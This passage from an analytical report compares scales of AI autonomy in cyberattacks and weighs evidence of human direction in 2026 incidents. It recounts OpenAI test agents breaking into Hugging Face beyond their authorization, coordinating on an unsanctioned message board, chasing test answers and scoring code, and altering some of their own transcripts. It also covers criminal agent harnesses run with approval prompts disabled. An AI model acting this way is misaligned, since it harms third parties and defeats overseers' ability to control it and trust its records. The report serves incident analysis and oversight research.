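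He uses the scale to argue that companies sell automated tools as autonomous ones. By his rule, a system that needs a person's click to continue is at level 3 at most. Yet he puts XBOW at levels 3 to 4, though he objects to its staff's review. He may regard a review after the work as less of an interruption than a click during it.

In *AI Malware*, the security company Recorded Future presents a scale for attackers' use of AI. Level 1 covers prototypes, level 2 covers attackers who use AI for familiar tasks, and level 3 covers attacks with AI built into them. At level 4, AI plans and uses tools with a person in the loop, and at level 5 it runs whole campaigns without human oversight. The lower levels measure how seriously attackers have adopted AI, not how independently it works. For example, PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program that uses Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code, is at level 1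 because it was experimental, while a criminal who asks a chatbot to write a phishing email is at level 2.

Recorded Future rates Anthropic's 2025 case at level 4 and says it fell short of level 5 because of "10% human intervention at some decision points". That misreads Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20 per cent, which was the human share of the effort, not a rate of intervention. The mistake doesn't change the rating, because level 5 allows no human oversight.

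Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* sorts attacks into three classes, which the security company calls a "gradient of autonomy". In an AI-generated attack, the AI produces something, such as a script or a fake website, and a person uses it. In an AI-augmented attack, the AI works during the attack. In an AI-orchestrated attack, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps.

Sophos's middle class depends more on when the AI runs than on how independent it is. It includes LameHug, a malicious program that requested new commands from a language model on each infected computer, and live voice cloning, where a criminal may be talking to the victim throughout. The top class, orchestration, can cover a whole attack or only the part after a person has broken in, so it doesn't show how much the agent did. Sophos's best example of an AI-orchestrated attack is Anthropic's 2025 case,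 which is one level below the highest on Recorded Future's scale.

The same level number means different things on different scales. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) puts 39 of 47 offensive AI systems (83 per cent) at level 3 of its scale, which means they have no approval step. A level 3 system still needs people on Mayoral-Vilches's scale, and it consults its user throughout on Feng's. A reader who knew only one of those two scales could take the survey's figure as evidence that people were closely involved, when it is evidence of little human approval.

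### One attack on eight scales

Suppose a gang spends a month building a harness for an AI agent. A member then types in the name of a company. The agent examines the company's network, finds a way in and stops, because the harness requires approval before any break-in. The member spends a minute reading the agent's proposal and approves it. The agent breaks in, moves through the network and copies the files it rates most valuable. It works for nine hours with no other human input.

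| Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 (of 1–5) | The user only approves a consequential step |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 (of A.0–A.5) | The agent does most tasks but needs input on a critical decision |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability C4 or higher; permission between A3 and A4 | The agent can pursue an open-ended goal; a person approves one step, but nobody supervises the rest |
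| Reavis | Level 3 (of 0–5) | The agent acts within a limit and asks when it reaches it |
| Mayoral-Vilches | Level 3 (of 0–5) | The agent plans, scans and exploits, but needs a click to continue |
| Recorded Future | Level 4 (of 1–5) | The agent plans and uses tools with a person in the loop |
| Sophos | AI-orchestrated (highest of three) | A person sets the goal and the agent carries out the steps |
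| *A Survey on Agentic Security* | Below level 3 | The attack has an approval step |

The attack doesn't fit cleanly on Zheng's permission scale. At A3, people approve the agent's actions, or the actions are reversible, or there is some way to limit the damage. At A4, people set the goal and limits in advance and approve nothing during the work. The gang approved one action and let the agent take the others without approval, including copying files, which can't be reversed.

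Most of the other ratings look fairly similar, but they diverge if the gang removes the approval step, which takes a person one minute. The attack then rises to level 3 in the survey and probably to level 4 on Reavis's scale. On Feng's scale, it reaches level 5 only if the gang can do nothing except watch and press stop. Sophos's label stays the same. The rating in Mayoral-Vilches's table also stays the same, because level 4 requires mitigation and the gang has no reason to fix its victim's flaws.

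The case changes if the agent also chooses the company. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so their scale starts after that choice. Reavis covers it at level 5, where the agent can set its own goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cover it on a goal complexity scale, separate from their autonomy levels, whose top grade includes agents that generate their own goals. An investigator who used only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels could miss that the agent chose the company, which is the most important change in the case.

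None of the ratings would change if the nine hours were nine minutes or nine days. Mayoral-Vilches argues that running for hours on a single goal doesn't make a system autonomous. But a defender would still want to know how long the gang could leave its agent alone.

No scale takes into account the month the gang spent building the harness either. During that month, people may have made many of the choices about goals and limits that they are supposed to make in advance under Zheng's A4. A rating of the attack alone would be the same if the gang had downloaded the harness on the day of the attack.

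### Reading an agent's code

An agent's code can show when the agent is supposed to stop for a person. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether raters could assess autonomy by reading the code without running the agent. Reading the code is cheaper than a live test and avoids the risk that the agent does damage during the test.

They studied applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for building agents, and scored each one low, middle or high on five attributes. Two concern the agent's possible impact: which actions it can take and how far the software confines it. The other three concern oversight: whether the interactions between agents follow a fixed order, how often the agents consult a person, and how much of the work people can see.

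Much of the scoring depends on a few settings. AutoGen, for instance, has a human-input setting with three values: always, terminate and never. An agent set to "never" doesn't wait for anyone, so it gets the highest autonomy score for that attribute. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, but if its developer has also set an automatic reply, it can carry on after a delay when nobody answers. The automatic reply would be visible in the code even if it didn't appear in the log.

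Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest autonomy score for actions, generally because they could run any code, and seven did for working without consulting a person. None got the highest autonomy score for observability, which would have meant keeping no logs. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults influences how much oversight many other products have.

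The method measures how autonomous an agent was designed to be. As Feng and colleagues point out, code doesn't capture how the user and agent interact. Even the design can be hard to score. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They think the answer may depend on the kind of action that needs approval. Dream Team was one of the seven applications with the highest score for not consulting people, yet it had a sub-agent that required a person.

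In the nine-hour case, the gang's code would confirm that the agent had to stop before the break-in. The agent would probably get a middle score for human input, a score that also covers agents that consult people only about when to finish. But investigators seldom have an attacker's code, and when they do, they still have to establish that the gang used the same version and settings in that attack.

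### Whether raters agree

A scale is of little use for comparing incidents if two people assign different levels from the same evidence. Zheng and colleagues designed their levels so that different reviewers would reach consistent conclusions, but they left the study of how reviewers actually assign them to future work.

Cihon and colleagues did measure how well their three raters agreed. Overall agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The raters agreed most on how the agents' interactions were organised (0.67) and on human input (0.65), and less on the agent's environment (0.60) and observability (0.47). They agreed least on which actions the agent could take (0.30), even though this seems like a factual question. Developers can add their own tools or other frameworks, so the relevant code may not be where a rater expects it. These figures are rough because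 they come from only ten applications.

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) got much better agreement between raters, 0.93 on a similar measure, but on a different task. They asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work, then sorted 1,535 answers by which of five levels of autonomy the developer would accept. The raters followed explicit rules. For example, an answer that let the AI act only after approval went to level 3, and one that let it act unless someone vetoed the action went to level 4. Raters could place unclear answers between two levels.

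The two results aren't directly comparable, but explicit rules probably helped. The survey task was also easier, because each developer had described the division of work in a sentence or two. The log of a nine-hour attack lists hundreds of actions and may not include such a description. Neither test involved rating a finished attack, so if two companies' incident reports differ by one level, nobody can yet tell whether the attacks differed or the raters judged them differently.

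### One level or a profile

The case for a single level is mostly practical. Reavis points to driving, where regulators, manufacturers and insurers can all use the same short label, although confusion over car automation shows that drivers don't always understand it. He would also use levels to decide who must authorise an agent and how often to review it. A business owner could approve a level 1 agent and check it once a year, while a level 4 agent would need approval from executives and perhaps a weekly review.

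Others already use a single level in this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses Feng's level 2 as one of its conditions for including a system. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that the developer should renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change. All of these uses need a clear cutoff between levels.

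Choudhuri and colleagues considered rating each function separately, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did, but chose a single scale. The developers they studied did very different kinds of work, from fixing bugs to mentoring, and one scale let the researchers compare them all. Sophos wants an even simpler measure, a quick label for an incident still under way, with a detailed analysis to follow.

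The opposing argument is that a single number hides important differences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each agent an "agentic profile" that rates four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), the complexity of its goals and the generality of its abilities. They contrast a financial agent that can only recommend trades with one that can make trades worth millions. If both work without supervision, an autonomy level alone won't distinguish them.

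Profiles have gaps too. To rate efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify an agent's environment as simulated, physical, or one the agent can affect only through people. A company's network fits none of these neatly, because the gang's agent acts on it directly and does lasting harm but handles no physical object.

For security work, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a maximum level of autonomy for each type of action in each phase of a system's life. It argues that most disputes about human oversight are about whether a person approves each action or sets limits in advance and supervises. In the nine-hour attack, the gang gave specific approval for the break-in and set limits in advance for everything else. A report that rated the actions separately could include both facts.

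On Reavis's levels, the profile of that attack would be 0 for choosing the company, 1 for the break-in and at least 3 for the rest. Anyone who needs a single level can still get one from the profile with a stated rule. A regulator worried about unsupervised damage might use the highest rating (at least 3), while someone asking whether the gang still needs people might use the lowest (0). The profile is the better record for comparing attacks because it can't be reconstructed from either number. However, it takes more work and gives raters more to disagree about, since each function needs its own judgement.

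## What evidence can show whether a person was directing the AI?

On any scale, the rating depends on what people did, including whether someone approved the break-in, corrected the agent or chose the files. This is usually harder to find out than what the agent did, because an agent has to send its commands through computers that log them, while a person can direct an attack by talking to a colleague in the same room. An investigator therefore has to check whether the available records would have captured human inputs before treating their absence as evidence.

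### Who holds the records

The company that runs the model has the most direct record, because its logs contain the text that went into the model. Those logs would show typed instructions and corrections, but not always who wrote them, since a harness can also generate prompts. If the harness waits for the operator to click an approval and then continues without telling the model, the logs may show only a pause. They would not include commands the operator ran by hand, orders given in another tool, or anything done with a model running on the attackers' own machines. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an entry in an online wiki, describes a single operator who used two AI platforms in a campaign of about seven weeks against nine Mexican government targets. Time the operator spent giving orders on one platform could look like absence in the other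 platform's logs.

The victim's telemetry shows what reached its computers and what happened there, but not the prompts given to the AI. It might reveal a person who logs in by hand or negotiates a ransom, but not an operator who only gives orders to an agent, because that operator never accesses the victim's systems directly.

A server captured from the attackers can contain the harness, its settings, saved prompts and chat histories. These may show what orders people gave and where the agent had to wait for a person. Gambit Security, which disclosed the Mexican case, worked from materials recovered from the attacker, and Google drew on a captured server for its 2026 claim. But a server holds only what the attackers saved there. They may have changed the settings since the attack, and orders sent through a phone or a second server would be missing.

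Outside investigators with access to the operator's systems can combine several kinds of records and question the staff. They still depend on the operator to hand over everything relevant. Criminals don't voluntarily give investigators this access, so this kind of evidence exists mainly for accidents and tests.

### Signs of a machine at work

Without the prompts, investigators have to infer who was in charge from how the intruder behaved. Speed is usually cited as a sign that the AI was in charge, though it can be weak evidence. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, investigators recovered 17,613 actions over just under 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put the average on the busiest day at one every 11 seconds. Ten people could keep up that pace, and a simple script could work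 much faster.

The time between an unexpected result and a sensible response is better evidence. Suppose an intruder meets an unfamiliar error and sends a suitably changed command two seconds later, and does this hundreds of times. That is too fast for a person to have read the errors, and a fixed script couldn't have adapted to them. Hugging Face made the related point, quoted by Willison (2026), that AI agents increase "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". But fast responses, like the request rates in Anthropic's 2025 case, can't rule out that someone gave the agent its instructions an hour earlier.

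Parallel work is also weak evidence that no person was directing the AI. Criminals have long used simple scripts to control thousands of hijacked computers at once, and one person can start 50 agents and direct them all.

Invented results, such as a password that doesn't exist, suggest that a language model took part. They don't show whether a person was directing it, because a person who copies commands from a chatbot will pass on the same inventions. Repeating a failed step is even less informative, since scripts, models and tired people all do it.

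Activity at all hours suggests that no single person was typing throughout, but a scheduled script or a group of people working in shifts could also produce it. Regular breaks, like the lunch hours and weekends in Anthropic's 2025 case, are better evidence of people's presence than constant activity is of their absence.

### What Hugging Face could see

On 16 July, three days after shutting the intruders out, Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and described a swarm of short-lived machines carrying out many thousands of actions. It thought the agents were using a harness built for security research, but didn't know which model they ran on or whose they were. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the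 "end to end" claim on 20 July and described the breach as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations.

Hugging Face claimed that AI drove the operation from end to end, but its telemetry could not have established this, because somebody had to start the operation outside the company's systems. Hugging Face thought the attacker might have either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an unrestricted model that anyone could download. In either case, a person could have been directing the model throughout. The claim turned out to be largely right about how the intrusion proceeded, but the company couldn't have known that at the time.

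OpenAI had disclosed that the agents were its own by the time Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July. The evidence was also much better, because Hugging Face had retrieved some of the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion, from an outside machine the agents were using as a base, and matched them with its own platform's logs. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the summary, which lists about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

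That total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover. Nearly 5,000 of them, or 28 per cent, date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered the company's production systems. The company's own telemetry would probably have missed most of these. Some of the evidence it did have was unreadable at first. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as a search run after the investigators decoded the agents' traffic.

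Hugging Face also had to correct its wording about how long the attack lasted. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the recovered campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only part of that time, from 11 to 13 July. Anyone who uses these dates to calculate how long the agents ran unattended has to specify which period they mean.

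The victim's records were good evidence of what happened to its systems, but much weaker evidence of who was acting and why. Investigators with access to the agents' reasoning found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, with a more complicated motive than the victim's records had suggested. The earlier summary that Schneier reprinted refers to a single agent and concludes that it wanted to steal the answers to a test, which was a reasonable inference because the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

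In September, outsiders with no access to either company's systems checked part of the reconstruction. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how they followed links that the agents had left on the public internet and decoded more than 80,000 payloads, or pieces of code and data. (This doesn't contradict the figure of 17,600, which counts actions rather than payloads.) Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched its own findings, although it hadn't known about this list of links. The match is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does little to show whether anyone had told them to do it, because the links held the agents' code and not their original instructions.

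### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and launched the agents, so it held records that several parties would hold between them in most criminal attacks. This is one reason the case is so well documented. Yet the company took a week after the intrusion ended to realise that its agents were responsible.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI staff to unexpected agent behaviour in a test, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach. It had also found an OpenAI hostname and an outside account that appeared in OpenAI's investigation.

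Neither company made the connection from its own records alone. Logs are also no use until somebody knows what to look for. If a journalist had asked OpenAI on 18 July whether its models were involved, an honest "we have seen no sign of it" would have been almost no evidence that they weren't.

### Outside investigators with access

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), saw more of the evidence than any other outsiders. Two of them work for METR, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also had a copy of an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents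 used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search could easily miss an agent that gave orders but didn't break into anything. On the third visit, OpenAI added a larger set covering agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a phase of a project, was part of the name of an agent that was one of the main coordinators. Three experienced investigators had overlooked a leading source of orders, even with hundreds of transcripts and help from OpenAI's staff. A human giving orders in an ordinary criminal case would be at least as easy to miss.

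#### What people contributed

OpenAI's staff chose the test, ExploitGym, which asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program. They turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. They launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some enough budget to run for days. Most agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

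The staff also unintentionally gave many agents a goal they probably couldn't reach by permitted means. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

People also had chances to stop the work. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, others found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and they took the service offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI let the tests resume on 7 July. A count based only on the agents' transcripts would miss these decisions to let the work continue, which people made without knowing where it would lead.

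#### What nobody directed

Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators reported any order from a person to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that all or nearly all the agents had started with an ExploitGym task and instructions to use only the specified flaw. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agents picked Hugging Face as a target, used login details they had found online, broke in, divided up the work and chose what to copy.

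The agents did direct each other, however. The coordinator mentioned above sent about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Agents also asked each other for permission. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another refused, saying this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first one complied.

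In a log, that exchange looks like a supervisor blocking a subordinate's request. An investigator who assumed that only people give orders and approvals would have wrongly concluded that there was plenty of human supervision. Investigators therefore have to trace each instruction to whoever wrote it. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. They were testing whether their data was complete, but the result also makes it unlikely that a person posted orders while posing as an agent.

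The transcripts also help to explain why activity rose and fell during the attack. Recorded actions rose from 1,135 on Friday 10 July to 7,677 on Saturday, then fell to 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. More agents had joined after new launches on 10 and 11 July, and a large fraction of those on the board stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. To the victim, this pattern could have looked like people choosing a weekend, when fewer defenders are at work. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but they think something outside the agents ended the runs, which could have been an automatic process or a person.

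The reasoning in the transcripts also corrected the victim's account of the motive. An AI analysis of 100 agents recruited in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in how OpenAI's software would score their answers, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. About 60 per cent seemed to care mainly about the scoring, and about 30 per cent mainly about the solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. Both motives came from the agents' attempts to pass the test, not from an instruction to attack a company.

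#### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. One was about the prompts and instructions the agents had received, but none was directly about whether a person had intervened during the attack. OpenAI's security measures and internal investigation were out of scope. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to request data and rely on the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. They saw no sign of redaction.

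Some records were missing. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, and an unknown fraction ended too early. Agents also exchanged some files and messages through other channels. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing.

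OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the places they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models.

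Wijk and colleagues needed AI agents to do most of the analysis because nobody could read so much text in six days. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked samples. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose, though they found no case of this.

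Finally, the agents had made small changes to about 7 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two accounts may refer to different logs, and the outside investigators didn't check OpenAI's report. An agent's own transcript is safer evidence when it agrees with a record the agent couldn't change. Here, Hugging Face's platform logs and the copies of messages on the board provided some protection against tampering.

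Despite these gaps, it is hard to see how a person could have steered the attack. They would have had to influence hundreds of agents without leaving a clear trace in the agents' reasoning, where the agents often discussed who had assigned them what. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that there was no human input at all after launch, and a person may have caused the sudden stop on 12 July.

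### What finding no human input proves

An investigator who can't read a whole log may check a random sample. Suppose that they examine 300 decisions and find no human input behind any of them. If people had really directed a fraction p of all the decisions, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − p)^300

When p is 1 per cent, this comes to 0.049, or about 5 per cent. The investigator can therefore be roughly 95 per cent confident that people directed no more than 1 per cent of the decisions. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3 ÷ n when n random checks find nothing.

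People who directed only one per cent of an operation could still have made many decisions. If each of the 6,280 clusters in Hugging Face's reconstruction counted as one decision, one per cent would be about 63. Anthropic reported only four to six critical human decision points per campaign in its 2025 case. If people had directed exactly six of the clusters, a random sample of 300 would miss all six about 75 per cent of the time. An investigator would have to read about 2,500 clusters to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. It makes more sense to read every decision about targets, entry and theft in full, and to sample only the routine steps.

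The rule also assumes that the log is complete. If 10 per cent of the decisions are missing, people could have directed all of those, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to nearly 11. Missing decisions are unlikely to resemble the rest. An order given by phone, for example, is missing from the harness log because a person gave it outside the harness. A larger sample of the same log still wouldn't include it.

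The investigator also has to recognise human inputs. If half of them look like harness-generated prompts, the limit in a complete log doubles from 1 to 2 per cent.

### A ladder of evidence

Claims that nobody was directing an AI can be ranked by what supports them:

| Rung | What supports the claim | Example | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assertion | Someone's word, with no account of the evidence | A company simply calls an attack "fully autonomous" | Almost anything |
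| 2. Behaviour | Speed, parallel work or hours of activity | Hugging Face's statement of 16 July | An operator giving orders to the agents |
| 3. One party's records | Prompts or harness logs, with a stated method of counting | A provider publishes its count of human inputs | Orders in other tools, and the party's own mistakes |
| 4. Matched records | Logs from separate sources that agree | Hugging Face's reconstruction, for the agents' actions | Orders that reached none of those logs |
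| 5. Outside review | Outsiders read records that the operator supplies | The investigation by Wijk and colleagues | Records that the operator didn't supply |
| 6. Independent audit | Outsiders choose the records, test whether they are complete and publish without needing permission | No published investigation of the Hugging Face incident | Orders that nobody recorded |

Anthropic's 2025 report falls between the second and third rungs, because it drew on logs but gave no method of counting. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the Hugging Face incident. This added expertise, but a review by a company the operator hired falls short of an independent audit.

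Claims about the same incident can be on different rungs. Both companies' records and outside review support the claim that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim that nobody told them to do so depends mainly on transcripts OpenAI supplied, so it reaches the fifth rung but not the sixth. Nobody has published enough evidence to establish whether a person stopped most of the agents on 12 July, so neither answer is on the ladder.

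## How well supported are the claims of attacks with no human involved?

Most of the 2026 claims about hostile attacks with no human involved are based on what researchers found on servers that attackers left exposed to the internet, including tools, settings, logs and sometimes stolen data. Careless operators are more likely to leave a server exposed, so these cases may not be typical. Researchers also tend to learn more from these servers about what the attackers built than about how an attack ran.

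To compare the claims, a reader needs to know what each one asserts, which stages of the attack it covers, what people did, what evidence is public and who has checked it.

### Google in September

On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal campaign that used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then assembled the agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of instructions and playbooks prepared in advance. The playbooks drove the scanning and theft, and the agents fixed errors without an operator.

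In this version, a person broke in and set up everything that followed. CyberInsider gives the same order of events. But ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* states that the attackers "used AI agents to compromise a cloud resource", so a reader who saw only that article would also attribute the break-in, a whole stage of the operation, to the AI.

The six hours are a good measure of the attacker's speed, but only an upper limit on how long the agents ran unattended, because SecurityBrief Asia includes planning and building the campaign in that time. If those took the attacker two hours, the agents can't have run unattended for more than four.

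The evidence for the agents' role seems fairly good, because investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, traced the campaign and learned enough to describe the prompt and playbooks. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google described such frameworks in its research as an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks.

### Google in November

Ten weeks later, Google announced what it called a critical inflection point. Its researchers had found a system they named exploit_agent, which follows updates to widely used software, works out which flaw each update fixes, and then writes and runs an attack.

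The scope of the claim varies by source. Otto quotes Google as writing that hackers used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers finding a flaw and using it. Otto's own summary is broader and has AI running the attack end to end, with no human in the loop at any stage. The title of Riley (2026), *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, is narrower and covers only the making of exploits. The title of Arghire (2026), *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, includes real attacks. The broadest wording is *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (Google, 2026), the headline of a post on Google's main blog that also promotes the company's AI security product.

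Even the broad versions of these claims cover only the intrusion. They don't establish who decided which software to watch or which countries to attack, or who used the stolen data.

Google's "for the first time" depends on its narrow wording, and can be right if it means the first hostile hackers to automate both finding and exploiting flaws. Security researchers had already reported in July that an agent was working unattended inside a Thai ministry's network, and no person had ordered the agents that broke into Hugging Face that month to do so.

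An important difference between Google's two cases is that a person broke in during the six-hour campaign, whereas the hackers built exploit_agent to break in by itself. But the ten weeks between the reports don't measure how quickly attackers made that change, because the hackers may have been running exploit_agent before September without Google knowing.

### What the staging server shows

According to Otto, Google's evidence came from a staging server, a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen data. The server held the system's code with Russian comments, a configuration file, and victim data that pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

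The code is evidence of autonomy by design. It can't show whether the hackers corrected the system by hand when it failed.

The configuration file contains evidence of a human role, an instruction telling the user to enter API keys for "auto-exploitation" in that file and not in a chat. API keys give a program access to a service such as a language model, so the hackers expected a person to set up the system and give it access to models. The mention of a chat suggests that people also typed instructions to an AI at some point, perhaps only while building the system. This is consistent with Google's claim if the loop begins after setup, but it rules out an operation in which people did nothing.

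The victims' data is the only evidence that clearly comes from real attacks. However, the server also held separate scripts for later stages of an intrusion, which a person could have run. To connect the data to exploit_agent, Google would need to show, for at least one French victim, when the system wrote the attack, when it ran the attack and when the data arrived, along with any commands people entered in between. Google may well have such records, but Otto's article doesn't mention any.

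The article also includes no count of successful attacks. One success would justify the word "first", but we need the number to judge how well the system works without help. After the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. If exploit_agent has a similar failure rate, it may run unattended all day but rarely break in.

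A low success rate would also make the human role harder to judge. Suppose the system attacked 500 websites and got into two. It could have made 498 failed attempts with nobody present, while a hacker repaired the code before each of the two that worked. The claim that the system attacks without a human in the loop would then be true only of the failed attempts.

Google's count of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) that attackers exploited doesn't support its claim, because the count doesn't show who was directing the attacks. Google counted 22 in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. Autonomous systems could have caused that increase, but so could people using AI to find flaws faster.

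Google's analysts did not name a group, and Otto writes that they "believe" this was the first such attack. The articles by Otto, Riley and Arghire all report the same Google research, so they do not confirm one another. One company's account of one server can reach at most the third rung of the ladder of evidence, and only if it includes a count of human inputs.

### CyberStrikeAI in Japan

Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) is more careful about the human role. ARTEX is an AI tool for security testing that other companies had linked to attacks in Japan and South Korea. Trend Micro's researchers analysed three servers that attackers had used against Japanese organisations and sorted them by how much the AI did. In the first case, an agent harness handled the whole process. In the second, a person led the attack and used AI for planning and making tools. In the third, there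 were only traces of AI in the tools.

The first attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program for security testing. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the program divided the work, from reconnaissance to a written report, among 44 agents. During a short period in October 2026, it tested at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. Trend Micro found a report for each organisation, all in the same format and with an index of evidence, and concluded that the program had produced them rather than an operator taking notes.

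Those 19 reports are better evidence of use than code alone because they came from actual runs. They show that a machine did the testing and the paperwork, but not whether someone started each run, chose its target or approved the next stage. The server environments that Trend Micro examined included target lists and command histories. A command history could help show whether someone did these things, since it may contain what a person typed.

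The number 44 only counts the parts into which the designers divided the work, so it doesn't measure autonomy either. The 19 organisations were not necessarily broken into. Trend Micro describes what happened to them as validation, which means checking whether suspected weaknesses were real.

Trend Micro calls the case "AI-driven", a weaker claim than Google's. The theft that The Hacker News describes happened in the second case, which a person led. That intruder took land and business records, Windows credentials and email data during a 24-day campaign. So the attack in which AI played the largest role wasn't clearly the most damaging.

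The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that most of the servers hosted tools such as ARTEX, and that JPCERT/CC, Japan's centre for responding to computer attacks, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. The number of attacks can't be worked out from this count, because one group may run dozens of servers. The number of attacks with no human involved is even harder to determine, because a person may be directing a tool that can work alone.

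### Thailand's finance ministry

The Thai case has more public detail than any of the others. Hunt.io, a security company, and Bob Diachenko, a security researcher and journalist, collected 585 files from a server in Hong Kong between 9 and 13 July 2026. The files included five logs from Hermes, a popular open-source agent. In *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026), they concluded that Hermes had "largely" driven the attack and introduced the attack as an example of agents working "without anyone watching".

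The logs support part of this claim. They record the agent at work, and they show that the operator actually used an option called YOLO, which removes the prompts for human approval. Hermes therefore didn't have to wait for permission before running commands it would otherwise have flagged as dangerous. But a person could still have followed the work and interrupted it, because Hermes had a web interface on the server and the operator also connected to the server directly.

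The operator gave some directions. Hunt.io and Diachenko report that the operator told Hermes to search a directory containing office documents and personnel records, and gave it a customised script. Other files contained tools written for the ministry's systems, some in several versions, and a list of possible passwords based on its department names. An AI may have helped to write these, but somebody had put considerable effort into this one target.

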